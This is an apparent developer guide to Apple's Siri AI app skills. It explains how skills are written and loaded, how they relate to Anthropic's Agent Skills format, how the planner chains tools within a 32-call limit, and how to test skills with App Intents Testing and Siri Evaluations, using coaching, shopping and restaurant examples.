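| Add to the notes unless the coach asks to replace them | One comment overwrites a season's worth of notes |
| Tell a reusable drill from its copy in a practice | A comment about Maya on one evening appears every time the coach uses the drill |
| Share the version of the item that the app provides for other apps | Siri AI sends the play's name without the play |
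| Ask if the item or the recipient is unclear | The plays go to the wrong Coach Jones |

The draft gives a reason only for the rule about reusable drills, which is meant to put feedback on the item the coach means. The other mistakes in the table are plausible, but Morgan doesn't report seeing any of them. He introduced the file as something he "could write", so it is an experienced developer's untested sketch.

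The draft covers Apple's four points unevenly. It gives a lot of detail about which item the coach means, but it names only one action and says little about the order of the steps. It doesn't forbid anything outright, although the rule about replacing notes comes close. The loose order may suit a library, because a coach could begin by searching, sharing or commenting. A skill for roster changes needs a firmer order, since one step depends on the result of another.

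The rule about reusable drills probably needs more detail, because it requires Siri AI to distinguish the drill from its copy but gives no method for doing so. The developer could add that comments about one player or one evening usually belong in the practice.

The draft also depends on tools that Morgan would have to provide, since it uses neither of the two intents in his example about Maya. Elite Hoops would need tools for tasks such as editing notes, and its plays and drills would have to be searchable.

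### The skills Apple wrote for its own apps

Viticci read Apple's skill for editing text in Notes and skills for managing files. The file skills are probably the other two of the three skills in the first beta.

Editing text is a good subject for a skill because an instruction often applies to only part of a note. If someone says "make the second paragraph shorter", Siri AI has to find that paragraph, select it and replace it without changing the rest. A model with only a general action for changing a note might rewrite the whole note.

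Apple's file skills describe their tools to the model by naming the corresponding commands in bash, a language programmers use to control a computer by typing. In bash, `mv` moves a file and `ls` lists the contents of a folder. Siri AI doesn't run these commands, because the tools are built on App Intents.

Viticci found this amusing, but it makes sense. Language models are trained on a lot of text about bash and hardly any about Apple's new file tools. Comparing a tool to `mv` is a short way to convey that it needs a file and a destination, and that it removes the file from its old location.

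Comparisons like this can also mislead. The bash command `rm` deletes a file immediately, whereas deleting a file in Finder normally moves it to the Trash. If a skill compared Finder's delete tool to `rm`, the model might wrongly warn people that they couldn't get the file back, so the skill would have to mention the difference.

Apple already had schemas for notes and files before it wrote these skills, so a subject with ready-made actions can still need instructions for combining them. Other developers can use the skills as examples of what Apple thought worth explaining, although they don't show how much the explanations improve Siri AI's results.

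### From Claude to Siri AI

Anthropic introduced skills for Claude in October 2025 and published the format that December as an open standard called Agent Skills, which any company can support in its own products. *Agent Skills discovery*, from specification.website, also traces the format to Anthropic.

Public Agent Wiki's *Agent Skills specification (agentskills/agentskills)* lists Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw among the agents that have adopted Anthropic's format. The wiki lets AI agents edit its pages, so it isn't a strong source, but Voorhees also compares Siri AI's skills to those in Codex and Claude Code. Codex comes from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google, so Anthropic's main competitors were using the format before Apple announced app skills.

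Programmers use skills in these agents for much the same reason a coaching app would. A coding agent already has tools to edit files and run tests, but it also needs guidance on using them. For example, a skill can include a company's rule that every change be tested first on an old version of its database. The online guide *agent skills* compares this guidance to procedural memory, which people use when they ride a bicycle or follow a familiar routine.

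The guide supports the idea with two 2023 papers. *Toolformer* (Schick et al.) showed that language models benefit from learning when and how to use tools. *Gorilla* (Patil et al.) showed that models call other software more reliably if they can look up its documentation, even when the software changes. Neither paper tested skills. *Toolformer* trained the model itself, whereas a skill only adds text for the model to read. *Gorilla* is closer to a skill, but its documentation described individual calls, not how to combine them.

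Apple was using the Markdown format for skills by November, five months after its engineers had defended schemas over Markdown skills. Benjamin Mayo, in Tsai's collection, thought app skills sounded very similar to what other AI models offered.

### What Apple takes from the specification

The specification defines a skill as a folder containing a `SKILL.md` file, whose front matter must have a name and a description. The name can be up to 64 characters long, may contain only lowercase letters, numbers and hyphens, and must match the folder's name. The description can be up to 1,024 characters long. The instructions can take any format, although the specification suggests including numbered steps, examples and unusual cases.

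Morgan's draft would meet these requirements. Its name matches its folder, and its description has exactly 100 characters. The description says what the skill does but leaves out the recommended sentence on when to use it.

Viticci writes that Apple is "fully supporting" the specification. This seems right for the required parts, but there is less evidence for the optional ones:

| Part of the specification | Siri AI in the first beta |
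|---|---|
| A `SKILL.md` file in its own folder | Yes, inside a skills bundle |
| A name and description | Yes |
| Instructions in Markdown | Yes |
| Loading the full instructions only when needed | Yes |
| Optional fields, such as a license or pre-approved tools | No evidence of support |
| Extra documents, templates and images | No evidence of support |
| Scripts that the agent can run | Apparently not |

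The biggest difference is that a skill for a coding agent can include scripts, small programs that the agent runs on the programmer's computer, for example to extract the text from a PDF. Siri AI acts through app intents, which the developer has to compile into the app. The commands that Viticci found in the firmware load a skill's instructions and return its response, but none of them runs a script. A developer who wanted Siri AI to calculate each player's average score would write an app intent for it.

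Extra documents matter mainly for long skills. The specification advises keeping `SKILL.md` under 500 lines and its instructions under 5,000 tokens (the words and word pieces that a model processes). Further material can go in separate files that the agent opens only if it needs them. If Siri AI can't open such files, developers would have to shorten long skills or split them into several. Neither Gubarenko nor Voorhees mentions an Apple limit on skill length.

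The optional fields are less important. One lists tools that the agent may run without asking for approval, but the specification calls it experimental and says that support varies between agents. Another states which product a skill is for, for example "Designed for Claude Code (or similar products)". Evidently, not every skill was expected to work in every agent.

### Could Claude or Codex use the same file?

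In a post that Tsai collected, the developer Steve Troughton-Smith wrote that Apple had implemented exactly what he was looking for, and that the Markdown files in an app would guide Siri "and, clearly, any agent like Claude or Codex". Those agents could read the files because they use the same format, but they would still need to find the files and have some way to carry out the instructions.

Claude Code and Codex load skills from their own folders, according to Public Agent Wiki's *Agent Skills SKILL.md format and frontmatter*. They wouldn't normally find a skill stored inside a coaching app. On a Mac, someone could copy the skill into the right folder by hand, or the developer could offer it as a download. On an iPhone, apps can't normally open each other's files.

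A draft convention led by the internet company Cloudflare could make skills easier to find. A publisher lists its skills at a standard address on its website, with a description, a link and a digest for each one. The digest is a code calculated from the file's contents, which lets an agent check that it has received the right version. The maker of a coaching app could use the convention to publish the app's skill on its website too.

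Finding the skill wouldn't give the agent access to the app. Morgan's draft includes an instruction to use the action for editing coaching notes. Siri AI can follow it if Elite Hoops offers that action as a tool, but Claude Code could read the same instruction and have no such tool. The developer could provide one through an MCP server, preferably under the same name so that the instruction still made sense. On a Mac, the coach could also create a shortcut that uses the action, because a coding agent can run shortcuts from the command line.

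Some of the instructions would need changes even then. Morgan's draft tells Siri AI to use what is on the screen, which a coding agent in a text window may not be able to see. His rules about basketball, such as the one about reusable drills, would carry over more easily.

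## What happens when Siri uses a skill?

Siri AI starts with only the names and descriptions of the available skills. If one fits the request, it opens that skill's full instructions and uses them to choose which of the app's tools to call. It reads each result before deciding on the next step, asks the user for any missing information, and finally reports what it did.

This description is based partly on Apple's engineers and documentation and partly on Viticci's reading of the beta firmware. The exact order of some steps is an inference.

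### The planner and four names from the beta

The planner, which the code in iOS 27 calls the "agentic planner", is the part of Siri AI that decides which tools and skills to use and in what order. According to Viticci, Apple had to improve it fundamentally for version 27.3, and it can now read an app's skills while handling a request. Apple therefore shouldn't need to train Siri's model on each skill in advance, as it did with schemas.

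Viticci found four items in the firmware that deal with skills:

| Name in the beta | What it does, according to Viticci | Probable place in the process |
|---|---|---|
| `available_skills` | Lists the skills Siri can choose from, with their names and descriptions | Before the model chooses a skill |
| `view_skill` | Loads the instructions for one skill | Once the model has chosen |
| `activated_skill_instructions` | Holds the loaded instructions for the current turn | While the model calls tools |
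| `get_skill_response` | Receives a skill's result or a follow-up question | When the work is finished or something is missing |

These names and short descriptions come from beta code and are not documented interfaces that developers can use. Viticci introduces all four as tools but describes `available_skills` and `activated_skill_instructions` as metadata. Those two are probably information that the planner gives to the model, while the other two are commands.

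### A request from start to finish

Suppose the imaginary coaching app is on the screen and a coach says, "Maya's moving up to the under-14 Tigers, and she'd like to keep number 12." The app has the roster skill from the previous section, which includes a rule to check jersey numbers before moving a player.

1. The planner gives the model the request and the list in `available_skills`.
2. The model compares the request with the descriptions and picks `roster-changes`, whose description mentions changing teams.
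3. `view_skill` loads the full text of the skill, which becomes the `activated_skill_instructions`.
4. The model searches for Maya and finds her on the under-12 team, so it knows that it has to move her, not add her.
5. It calls the list players tool for the under-14 team and finds that another player already wears number 12.
6. It asks the coach for a different number. The question probably reaches the planner through `get_skill_response`.
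7. The coach picks 21. The model calls the move player tool and tells the coach that Maya is now on the under-14 team.

The first three steps have the best support. Morgan also writes that Siri reads the description to decide whether a skill applies and then reads the instructions. Steps 4 and 5 are inferences from how tool calling normally works, and they assume the model follows the skill's advice.

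The role of `get_skill_response` is the least certain. If the planner has to "receive" a skill's result, the skill may run as a separate task, perhaps with its own copy of the model, and return the result at the end. Some coding agents delegate subtasks this way, which keeps the details of each tool call out of the main conversation. But the name could also refer to the output of a single model that does everything, which would also fit the steps above.

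### Why Siri reads only the descriptions first

A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window has to hold the conversation, tool descriptions, the results of earlier tool calls and any instructions from skills. Developers measure this text in tokens, and an English word averages a little more than one token.

Suppose Siri AI has ten skills to choose from, each with a description of 50 tokens and instructions of 1,000 tokens:

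| Text from skills in the context window | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Ten descriptions | 10 × 50 = 500 |
| Ten descriptions and one set of instructions | 500 + 1,000 = 1,500 |
| Ten descriptions and ten sets of instructions | 500 + 10,000 = 10,500 |

Loading everything would take seven times as much space as loading one skill, and most of the text would be irrelevant to the request. It could also confuse the model. For example, a rule about adding to existing notes is useful for a coaching library but might cause mistakes if the user asks another app to replace a paragraph.

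Gubarenko reports that Apple's engineers mentioned an 8,000-token context window for the model that apps can run on newer devices. The ten full skills wouldn't fit in it. Siri AI handles tool requests on Apple's servers, where the window may well be larger, but extra text still takes time to process.

The model reads the descriptions first and decides whether to open a skill before it reads the instructions. The developer therefore has to put any information about when to use the skill in the description, because in the instructions it would come too late to affect that decision.

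Morgan's description for `coaching-library` mentions adding notes to drills. A coach who says "Maya has to pass sooner on the press break" is giving a note without using the word, and Siri AI might not connect the comment to the skill. It could still find the tool for editing notes and call it directly. The comment might then end up on the reusable drill instead of that evening's practice, because the rule for choosing between them is in a file that Siri AI never opened. The coach would see the misplaced note but no sign that a skill could have helped.

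A description can also be too broad. If the coaching app had a skill for "anything to do with basketball", Siri AI might open it for a request that needed a more specific skill. Siri AI might also open the wrong skill if two had similar descriptions.

It is unclear how many skills `available_skills` normally contains. Skills may become available only when the context points to their app, as tools do. If the list instead covered every app on the device, the descriptions alone would take 25,000 tokens for 50 apps with ten skills each.

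### Example: ordering a pair of shoes

Apple gives searching for a product, adding it to a cart and placing an order as examples of what Siri AI could do in an app. The rest of this example is imaginary.

A customer asks a shopping app for "the blue running shoes I saved, size 9, here by Friday". The app's skill for orders includes rules to mention any extra charge and to get the customer's approval before buying anything.

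| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open the ordering skill | The skill's name | The full instructions |
| Call "search saved items" | "Blue running shoes" | One match, the Harrier 3, at $95 |
| Call "add to cart" | Harrier 3, size 9 | A cart with one item, total $95 |
| Call "get checkout options" | The cart | Delivery on Thursday for $12 or on Saturday for free; two saved cards |
| **Ask the customer** | The $12 charge and the two cards | Thursday, with the Visa card |
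| Call "set payment and delivery" | Thursday, Visa | A new total of $107 |
| **Ask the customer** | The shoes, size, delivery day, card and total | Approval |
| Call "place order" | The approved cart | An order number |

Siri AI makes five calls to the app's tools, not counting the step that opens the skill. Each call depends on an earlier result. For instance, the search returns an identifier for the Harrier 3, which the app needs to put the right shoes in the cart.

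The customer has to choose a delivery option and a card. Siri AI could work out from "by Friday" that only Thursday delivery is fast enough, but the customer didn't know it would cost $12 and might prefer to wait until Saturday. The app also can't determine which card to use. It makes sense to ask about both at once, after Siri AI has the options, because a question about delivery at the start couldn't include dates or prices.

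The second decision is more important because the next call spends the customer's money. A rule in the skill isn't enough to protect the customer, since Siri AI can call "place order" without opening the skill, so the developer should also build a confirmation into the app intent. App Intents lets an action's code stop and ask the user to confirm before it continues.

Apple's *App Intents updates* lists another kind of confirmation, introduced in June 2026, for destructive or sensitive actions on shared or public content. A private shoe order doesn't seem to qualify, so the developer shouldn't rely on that confirmation here.

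### Follow-up questions

Siri AI may need to ask a question for several reasons:

- A tool needs a value that the user hasn't given, such as a shoe size.
- A search returns more than one possible match, such as two contacts called Coach Jones.
- The skill includes a rule to ask in a certain situation, such as when a jersey number is already in use.

The first two can happen without a skill. A skill is most useful for the third, because the model has no other source for the rule that two players on one team shouldn't share a number.

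Morgan lists "when to ask a follow-up" among the things he would explain in a skill. His draft can also prevent unnecessary questions, because it tells Siri AI to keep using the items the coach has already chosen.

Siri AI may keep a skill's instructions for only one turn. Viticci's description of `activated_skill_instructions` refers to "the current turn", which normally means one message from the user and everything the assistant does in response. Morgan's coach asks for the press break plays in one message and asks Siri AI to email them in a second. If the instructions last for only one turn, Siri AI would have to open the skill again to see the rule about keeping the coach's selection.

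It might not do so, since the second request mentions Mail and doesn't name Elite Hoops. The conversation still contains the plays, so the model could probably work out what "those play notes" means without the rule. A developer should be more careful with a rule that protects data, such as a rule to add to notes instead of replacing them. Such a rule is safest in the tool, which could add text by default and replace existing text only if a separate parameter is set to "yes".

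### The limit of 32 tool calls

Siri AI can make up to 32 tool calls within a skill, according to Gubarenko's notes from the lab on 5 November. Voorhees gives the same number. The shoe order used only five, but requests that repeat an action for many people or items can reach the limit quickly.

For example, a coach might ask Siri AI to message a parent of every player who missed practice. Finding the players takes one call. If Siri AI then needs two calls per player, one to look up the parent and one to send the message, it can deal with 15 players in 31 calls, but 16 players would take 33.

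The engineers recommended tools that support batch operations, which handle many items in one call. If a coach wants to archive 40 players at the end of the season, a tool that archives one player at a time would need 40 calls, while a tool that accepts a list would need only one, plus a search to find the players.

Apple provides a type called `EntityCollection` for such lists. It passes the players' identifiers to the tool without first loading each player's full record, which may include a photo and years of notes. The app can then load only what it needs.

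Batch tools are also better for groups that fit within the limit. To archive 25 players separately, the model would have to write 25 almost identical calls and keep track of who was left. It could skip someone, and each call would add text to the context window.

Neither account of the lab explains what Siri AI does when it reaches the limit, or whether opening the skill counts as a call. If it simply stopped, 31 of the coach's 40 players would be in the archive and nine would still be on the team, because the search for them would have used one call. Developers can test this in the preview, but it would be safer to design tools that stay well below the limit.

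### Slow actions

Each app intent normally has 30 seconds to finish, whether it runs from Siri, Shortcuts or another part of the system. Apple engineer Moe Mehrabi explained the limit at the June 2026 developer conference, in a session that *App Intents are Limited to Thirty Seconds* quotes. His example was a travel photo app whose uploads to a shared album kept failing because large files took too long.

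Apple's solution is `LongRunningIntent`, which lets an action continue in the background. The developer puts the slow work inside a function called `performBackgroundTask` and has to report progress as the work runs. Mehrabi's app divides each photo into chunks and reports progress after uploading each one, so the system can detect that the upload hasn't stalled. The progress appears automatically as a Live Activity with a stop button.

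The developer can also add `CancellableIntent`, so that the system warns the app before ending an action and gives the reason. For example, the user may have pressed stop, time may have run out, or the system may need the resources for something else. The app can then delete a half-uploaded photo or cancel its request to the server.

Mehrabi gave this explanation before Apple announced custom tools and skills. Tools are app intents, so the 30-second limit presumably applies to each call, not to the whole skill. In theory, 32 calls of 30 seconds would take 16 minutes, plus the model's processing time between calls. Few people would wait that long, so the limit on each call matters more in practice.

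A skill may also need the result of a slow action before it can continue. If a coach asks Siri AI to upload a game video and then send the team a link, the link won't exist until the upload is complete. A developer on Apple's forum asked about actions like this, which accept a request immediately but return a result seconds or minutes later. `LongRunningIntent` keeps the upload going, but Mehrabi's explanation doesn't cover how Siri AI would receive the link and send it to the team.

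One solution is for the upload tool to take the team as a second parameter and post the link in the app when the video is ready. Siri AI would then only have to start the upload and tell the coach that the link will follow.

The Live Activity may also help, because it is one way an app's tools become available to Siri AI. If the developer has made a tool for this, the coach could switch to another app while the video uploads and ask how much is left without naming the coaching app.

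### When a step fails

In the Apple forum thread *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asked how the system handles an action that fails or only partly completes during a multi-step request. The thread was part of an event about a different framework, and an Apple engineer suggested asking in the main forums.

In most systems that use tool calling, the software returns an error to the model as the result of the call, and the model decides what to do next. If Siri AI works this way, the wording of the error affects how well it can respond. It can offer the customer another size if the error is "Size 9 is sold out, but 8.5 and 9.5 are available", but not if the error is only "Error 409".

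When a step fails, the steps before it normally stay in effect. Tools need an internet connection, so a customer who loses it halfway through the shoe order might be left with the shoes in the cart and no order. That does little harm, because the customer can finish the purchase later. None of the four items Viticci found appears to undo completed steps, so a developer who wants Siri AI to be able to reverse a change should probably provide a tool for it.

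Failures are more serious when it's unclear whether an action succeeded. Suppose "place order" sends the order to the shop, but the reply takes longer than 30 seconds. Siri AI might get an error and try again, and the customer could end up with two pairs of shoes. Programmers usually prevent this by giving each order a unique code before sending it. If the shop receives the same code twice, it replies with the details of the first order instead of creating another.

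The developer could add instructions to the skill for when a task fails partway, such as checking for an existing order before trying again and telling the customer which steps are complete. A coach who has just moved half a team would find a list of the players still to move more useful than a message that something went wrong.

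## When should a developer use a schema, a tool, a skill or a single combined action?

A developer should use a schema where one fits, and a tool for other actions that people are likely to ask for. A skill helps when Siri AI needs information about the subject, or when the steps vary from one request to the next. Steps that must always run in the same order belong in a single action. Gubarenko and Voorhees report that Apple's engineers gave broadly this advice at the November labs.

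| | Schema | Tool | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines it | Apple | The developer | The developer |
| What it covers | A common action or kind of content in one of Apple's domains | One action on any subject | Advice on combining an app's tools |
| How Siri AI finds it | The app's name or the person's history | Context that points to the app | The skill's description |
| Who has tested it | Apple, apart from the app's own code | Only the developer | Only the developer |
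| What it can't do | Cover subjects outside the domains | Work offline | Fix the order of steps or block a direct tool call |

### Using a schema where one fits

At the June lab, before there were tools to compare schemas with, someone asked whether schemas gave an app an advantage with Siri. According to Apple's summary, the engineers didn't like the word "advantage" and said that schemas were simply how Apple's AI features reason about an app.

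Schemas have two advantages over tools. Apple has already trained Siri on the schemas, which is why its engineers still call them the best option. A schema can also work when nothing in the context points to the app, because Siri can use the person's history. Someone looking at a map could say "Tell Glow I'm late" and reach UnicornChat, but a custom tool for sending messages wouldn't be available in that situation.

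A schema doesn't have to fit an app perfectly. One developer at the June lab had a time-tracking app whose timers and calendar entries didn't quite match Apple's schemas. The engineers said even a partial match, such as the timers, was worth adopting, but they advised against forcing content into an unsuitable type.

Developers have less reason to accept a schema that fits poorly now than they did in June. The developer whose tasks didn't belong to the list that the reminder schema requires can offer "add a task" as a tool instead of inventing a list for each one. Apple won't have trained Siri AI on that tool, but the description will at least match what the app does.

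An app can combine schemas from several domains with App Shortcuts and its own search. A developer who adds tools should probably keep any existing App Shortcuts, because Apple's HomePod speaker can run them but doesn't have the new Siri. A coach could still add a player through a HomePod by saying the shortcut's fixed phrase.

### What belongs in a tool and what belongs in a skill

The engineers warned developers not to use a skill as a substitute for well-designed tools. Suppose the coaching app has a tool called "Update player" with a parameter called "Status", which can be 1, 2 or 3. The developer could write a skill to explain that 2 means injured. That would help whenever Siri AI opened the skill, but Siri AI can also call the tool without opening the skill, and then it would have to guess what the numbers mean.

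Replacing the numbers with a fixed list of "active", "injured" and "archived" would be better. The model would then have the right words whenever it considered the tool. People who build their own shortcuts would benefit too, because Shortcuts doesn't need the skill.

Information about a single tool should generally go in that tool's title, description or parameters. A skill is for knowledge that doesn't fit there. For example, a coach might ask for "a practice for eight players, working on what went wrong on Saturday". Siri AI has to read the notes from Saturday's game, find drills for those problems and leave out any that need ten players. If the coach hasn't said how long the practice will be, it may also have to ask. An experienced coach would know not to leave the most demanding drill until everyone is tired, and the developer can put that in the skill in one sentence.

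A combined action would be a poor fit for this request because the steps depend on what the coach has said and what the notes contain. Morgan says the "app intents still do the work", so the skill needs good tools for searching notes and building a practice plan.

Siri AI can chain tools without a skill, so a developer can start without one. If the model makes a mistake that a clearer tool wouldn't prevent, that is a good reason to write a skill.

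### When the steps must run in order

A skill guides the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the steps run in order. This matters most when the wrong order does damage.

Suppose that starting a new season in the coaching app takes three steps: saving the old season's statistics, resetting them to zero and opening the new season. If each step is a separate tool, a skill can include the instruction to save first. The model will probably follow it, but if it ever resets first, the coach loses a season of records. If the coach says, "Set the Tigers' stats back to zero," Siri AI could also call the reset tool directly, without opening the skill.

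For a sequence that must always run A, then B, then C, the engineers recommended one deterministic tool, meaning a tool that carries out the same steps in the same order every time. In the coaching app, its main function might look like this:

```swift
func perform() async throws -> some IntentResult {
    try await Seasons.saveStatistics(for: team)
    try await Seasons.resetStatistics(for: team)
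    try await Seasons.openNewSeason(for: team)
    return .result()
}
```

The app runs these lines in order. If saving fails and reports an error, the function stops before the reset. The model only has to decide that the coach wants a new season, and for which team.

The developer should also leave the marker off the separate intent for resetting statistics, or the combined tool would protect nothing.

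An action that combines several steps can still follow the engineers' advice to keep each tool focused. "Start a new season" is one task for the coach, even if it takes three lines of code. A tool that could save, reset or open a season, depending on a parameter, would be much less focused, because the model would have to choose among three tasks each time.

Combined actions are less flexible than separate tools. A coach who wants to open a new season but keep adding to the old totals would need another tool, or an extra option in this one. The three steps together must also finish within the 30 seconds that an app intent is normally allowed.

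### How errors add up

Even when the order does no harm, a long chain of tool calls gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose Siri AI makes the right choice 97% of the time at each step, and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another. The chance of getting every step right is then 0.97 multiplied by itself once for each step:

| Steps | Chance that every choice is right |
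|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 32, the most calls allowed within a skill | 38% |

The 97% is an assumption for this example, not a measurement of Siri AI. To get all ten steps right 97% of the time, the model would need to choose correctly about 99.7% of the time at each step.

Real errors tend to cluster in requests that are confusing from start to finish rather than occur independently, so more of the other requests succeed than the table suggests. The model can also recover from some mistakes, for example by searching again if it finds the wrong player. But a long chain fills the context window with earlier results, which could make later choices less reliable.

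The same calculation can be used to compare a skill with a combined action. If a good skill raised the success rate at each step from 97% to 99%, all ten steps would succeed about 90% of the time instead of 74%. If the developer put all ten steps into one tool, the model would make only one choice, and it would be right 97% of the time even without a skill. The tool's code could still fail, for instance if the connection dropped, but it wouldn't run the wrong step.

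### Acting on many items at once

Archiving 50 notes one at a time would exceed the limit of 32 calls, but after a search finds the notes, a batch action that accepts a list can archive them all in one call.

If the app can select the notes itself, Siri AI may not need the search. For example, a tool for archiving files that nobody has opened in over a year could take a date as its parameter, and the app's code could find every file last opened before then. This is more reliable than having the model assemble the list, but it only works for selections the developer has planned for. A tool that takes a list is more flexible because the list can hold any notes the person describes.

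For long lists, an `EntityCollection` is also faster than an ordinary list, because it passes only the identifiers. Apple's *EntityCollection* gives the example of an action that turns off several alarms. The code only needs to know which alarms to turn off, so it doesn't load their times or names.

Cassinelli's *Get Significant Siri AI Performance Improvements With Large EntityCollections* reproduces an Apple demonstration in which a shortcut finds and tags 1,000 photos. The shortcut took 1,199 milliseconds with an ordinary list and 4 milliseconds with an `EntityCollection`.

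That is a big difference for a thousand photos, but for 50 notes an ordinary list would add only about 60 milliseconds, too little to notice, if notes load as quickly as the photos did. For a small group, almost all the benefit comes from replacing 50 calls with one.

Some actions need the full items. To email a parent of every player, for example, the app has to load the parents' addresses. The code can call `resolvedEntities()`, which fetches the items and keeps them in memory in case the action needs them again.

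A batch action also makes a mistake more serious, because one wrong call can archive 50 notes instead of one. The developer can have the action show the number of notes and ask for confirmation if there are more than a few.

### Example: a restaurant booking app

An app for booking restaurant tables would probably need all of these routes:

| Request | Best choice |
|---|---|
| "Search the app for ramen" | The search schema in the system domain |
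| "Tell the restaurant we're ten minutes late" | The messages schemas, if the app has a chat with restaurants |
| "Is there a table for four at Lucia's on Friday?" | A tool |
| "Change Friday's booking to five people" | A tool |
| "Book the eight o'clock table" | A combined action |
| "Cancel everything I've booked in March" | A batch action |
| "Find somewhere for my parents' anniversary before the theatre" | A skill that uses the tools above |

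A booking has a date, a time and a place, like a calendar event, but creating a calendar event doesn't reserve a table. If the app used a calendar schema to make bookings, someone who said "put dinner with Sam on Friday" might end up with a reservation and a deposit to pay. A tool called "Book a table" is much harder to confuse with a calendar entry.

Booking a restaurant table needs a combined action because the app has to hold the table, take the deposit and confirm the reservation, in that order. If it took the deposit first, another customer might get the table before the app held it, and if it confirmed first, the restaurant might keep a table for someone whose card didn't work. The developer therefore shouldn't offer "take deposit" as a separate tool. The code should ask the customer to approve the deposit before charging it, and release the table if the payment fails.

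Checking which tables are free should stay separate from booking, even though it always comes first. The customer has to see the available times before choosing one, and may decide not to book at all. In general, a combined action can include everything the app does after the customer chooses, but it shouldn't make the choice for them.

The anniversary request is different because the app can't know in advance which steps it will need. The customer may already have a restaurant in mind, or may know only when the play starts. A skill for such requests could be quite short:

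```markdown
---
name: plan-a-meal
description: Finds and books a restaurant for an occasion. Use when
  someone mentions an event, a guest's tastes or other plans that day.
---
- If the guests have a show afterwards, look for tables at least two
  hours before it starts.
- If the restaurant they want is full, try half an hour earlier or
  later before suggesting another one.
- For a celebration, offer to add a note for the restaurant.
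```

The skill leaves out the deposit because the booking action already handles it. It also leaves out allergies, although they are part of planning a meal, because Siri AI might call the booking tool without opening the skill. This could happen if the customer says, "Book Lucia's for eight, and Mum's allergic to nuts." The developer should therefore give the booking tool an "Allergies" parameter, so the model can pass on the information whether or not it reads the skill.

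## How can a developer tell whether a skill works?

Apple's engineers recommend testing in two stages. The developer first uses the App Intents Testing framework to check that the app's actions and searches work, then uses Siri Evaluations to check whether Siri AI picks the right tools and skills for a set of requests. This order makes faults easier to trace. If Siri AI adds a note to the wrong drill, and the developer already knows that the search returns both that drill and the right one, the model probably chose the wrong result.

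### Testing the app's own code

The first stage covers deterministic behavior, where the same input should always give the same result. A test names an intent and sets its parameters directly, so no language model interprets a sentence. Apple's *App Intents Testing*, the framework's reference page, explains that the intent runs outside the test program, the same way Siri or Shortcuts would run it.

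In Apple's recorded session *Validate your App Intents adoption with AppIntentsTesting*, an engineer ran a five-line test of a calendar app called CometCal on a phone that had three calendars. When the test finished, the phone had a fourth calendar, a red one called Occupy Saturn.

The imaginary coaching app would need tests like these:

| What to test | Example | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
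| An action | Add Maya to the Tigers with number 12 | The app saves her without the number |
| A search | Look for "press break" | The results leave out the copy in tonight's practice |
| The Spotlight index | Look for a drill created a moment ago | The app never added it to the index |
| The link between the screen and an entity | Open Maya's page and check which player it refers to | The page still refers to the previous player |

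The session also covers intents written only for tests. The coaching app could have one that creates two teams called the Tigers, so that every test starts with the same data. The developer shouldn't mark this intent as a tool.

Passing these tests doesn't mean that Siri AI will choose the right action. In the Apple forum thread *Sirikit to AppIntent Migration*, iOS engineer Divya Ravi asked how to check that people can reach an intent in natural language. An Apple engineer recommended App Intents Testing, because it uses the same code path as Siri, and said that passing tests mean the system can reach the intent. But the system may be able to run "add a player" and still not connect it with "Maya made the team".

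### Testing Siri AI's choices

According to Gubarenko, the engineers at the lab on 5 November described Siri Evaluations as a way to check Siri's trajectory, the series of tools and skills it chooses in a given scenario. AI Strides' *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to Developers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of other outlets' reports, adds that developers can script the requests and measure the responses.

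AI Strides recommends testing with the app both on screen and in the background. The context determines which custom tools are available, so if the coach is reading email, the test should use a request that names the app.

A unit test that runs once isn't enough to show that a skill works, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. If Siri AI handles a request correctly 80% of the time, a single run will usually pass and hide the problem. Apple's *Meet the Evaluations framework* (2026), a session on testing AI features in apps, makes the same point and recommends collecting statistics over many results.

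Small samples can still be misleading. Suppose Siri AI gets 16 out of 20 runs right, and after the developer rewrites a description it gets 18. The new description may be better, but even if the true success rate were still 80%, Siri AI would get 18 or more right in about one of every five sets of 20 runs. A rise from 160 to 180 out of 200 would be much stronger evidence, since chance alone would produce a score that high in less than one of every thousand sets of 200.

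Several sequences of calls can also be correct. Siri AI might search for a drill before or after opening a skill, and an extra search does no harm. But editing the notes before finding the drill would be wrong. So the developer has to decide which calls are essential, which values they need and where the order matters.

### Why not ask another model to grade the answers?

Siri Evaluations doesn't use a judge, a second language model that developers often use to score each answer from an AI feature. Apple supports judges in a separate framework, called Evaluations, for AI features that developers build into their own apps.

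Apple's sample project *book tracker using evaluations to evaluate an intelligent feature* shows where each method is useful. The app generates tags for books. Ordinary code can count the tags and check that they include a genre, but it can't easily determine whether they are useful, so a judge scores their usefulness. The developer first compares the judge's scores with a human expert's to see whether to trust the judge. The project tests the app's search assistant by comparing the assistant's tool calls with the expected ones.

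A judge that saw only Siri AI's reply could miss a serious mistake, such as a change to the wrong drill. The reply "I've added a note that Maya should pass sooner" doesn't identify the drill, but the parameters of the tool call do.

A correct trajectory doesn't guarantee a good result. If a coach asks for a practice for eight players, Siri AI might call all the right tools and still put the most tiring drill last. Someone who knows basketball should read a sample of the plans.

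### A test case: the note about Maya

Suppose the coaching app is on the screen and the coach says, "Add a note to the press break drill that Maya should pass sooner." The drill is in the library, and tonight's practice has its own copy, which already includes the note "Start from the left side". The app has a skill called `practice-notes`. The developer expects this path:

1. Siri AI opens `practice-notes`.
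2. It calls the search tool with "press break" and gets both versions of the drill.
3. It calls the tool for editing notes with the copy from tonight's practice and the new comment.
4. The copy now has both notes, and the library drill hasn't changed.

Siri Evaluations can check the first three steps. The last step depends on the app's code, so it also needs a test in App Intents Testing.

**Siri AI adds the comment to the library drill.** The developer should first check whether Siri AI opened the skill. If it didn't, the skill's description is the likely cause. The description "Manages practice notes" gives the model little reason to open the skill for a comment about passing. A better one would be "Records a coach's feedback on drills. Use when a coach comments on a player or on how a practice went."

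If Siri AI did open the skill, the instructions probably need work. A rule to "choose the right version of the drill" gives no way to tell which version is right. The developer could replace it with "If the comment is about one player or one practice, use the copy in that practice."

**Siri AI picks the right copy but deletes the old note.** This could happen if the editing tool has a parameter called "Notes" and the app expects the complete new text. The model fills in only the sentence about Maya, and the app replaces the old note with it. The safest fix is to rename the parameter "Text to add" and have the app add the text to the existing note.

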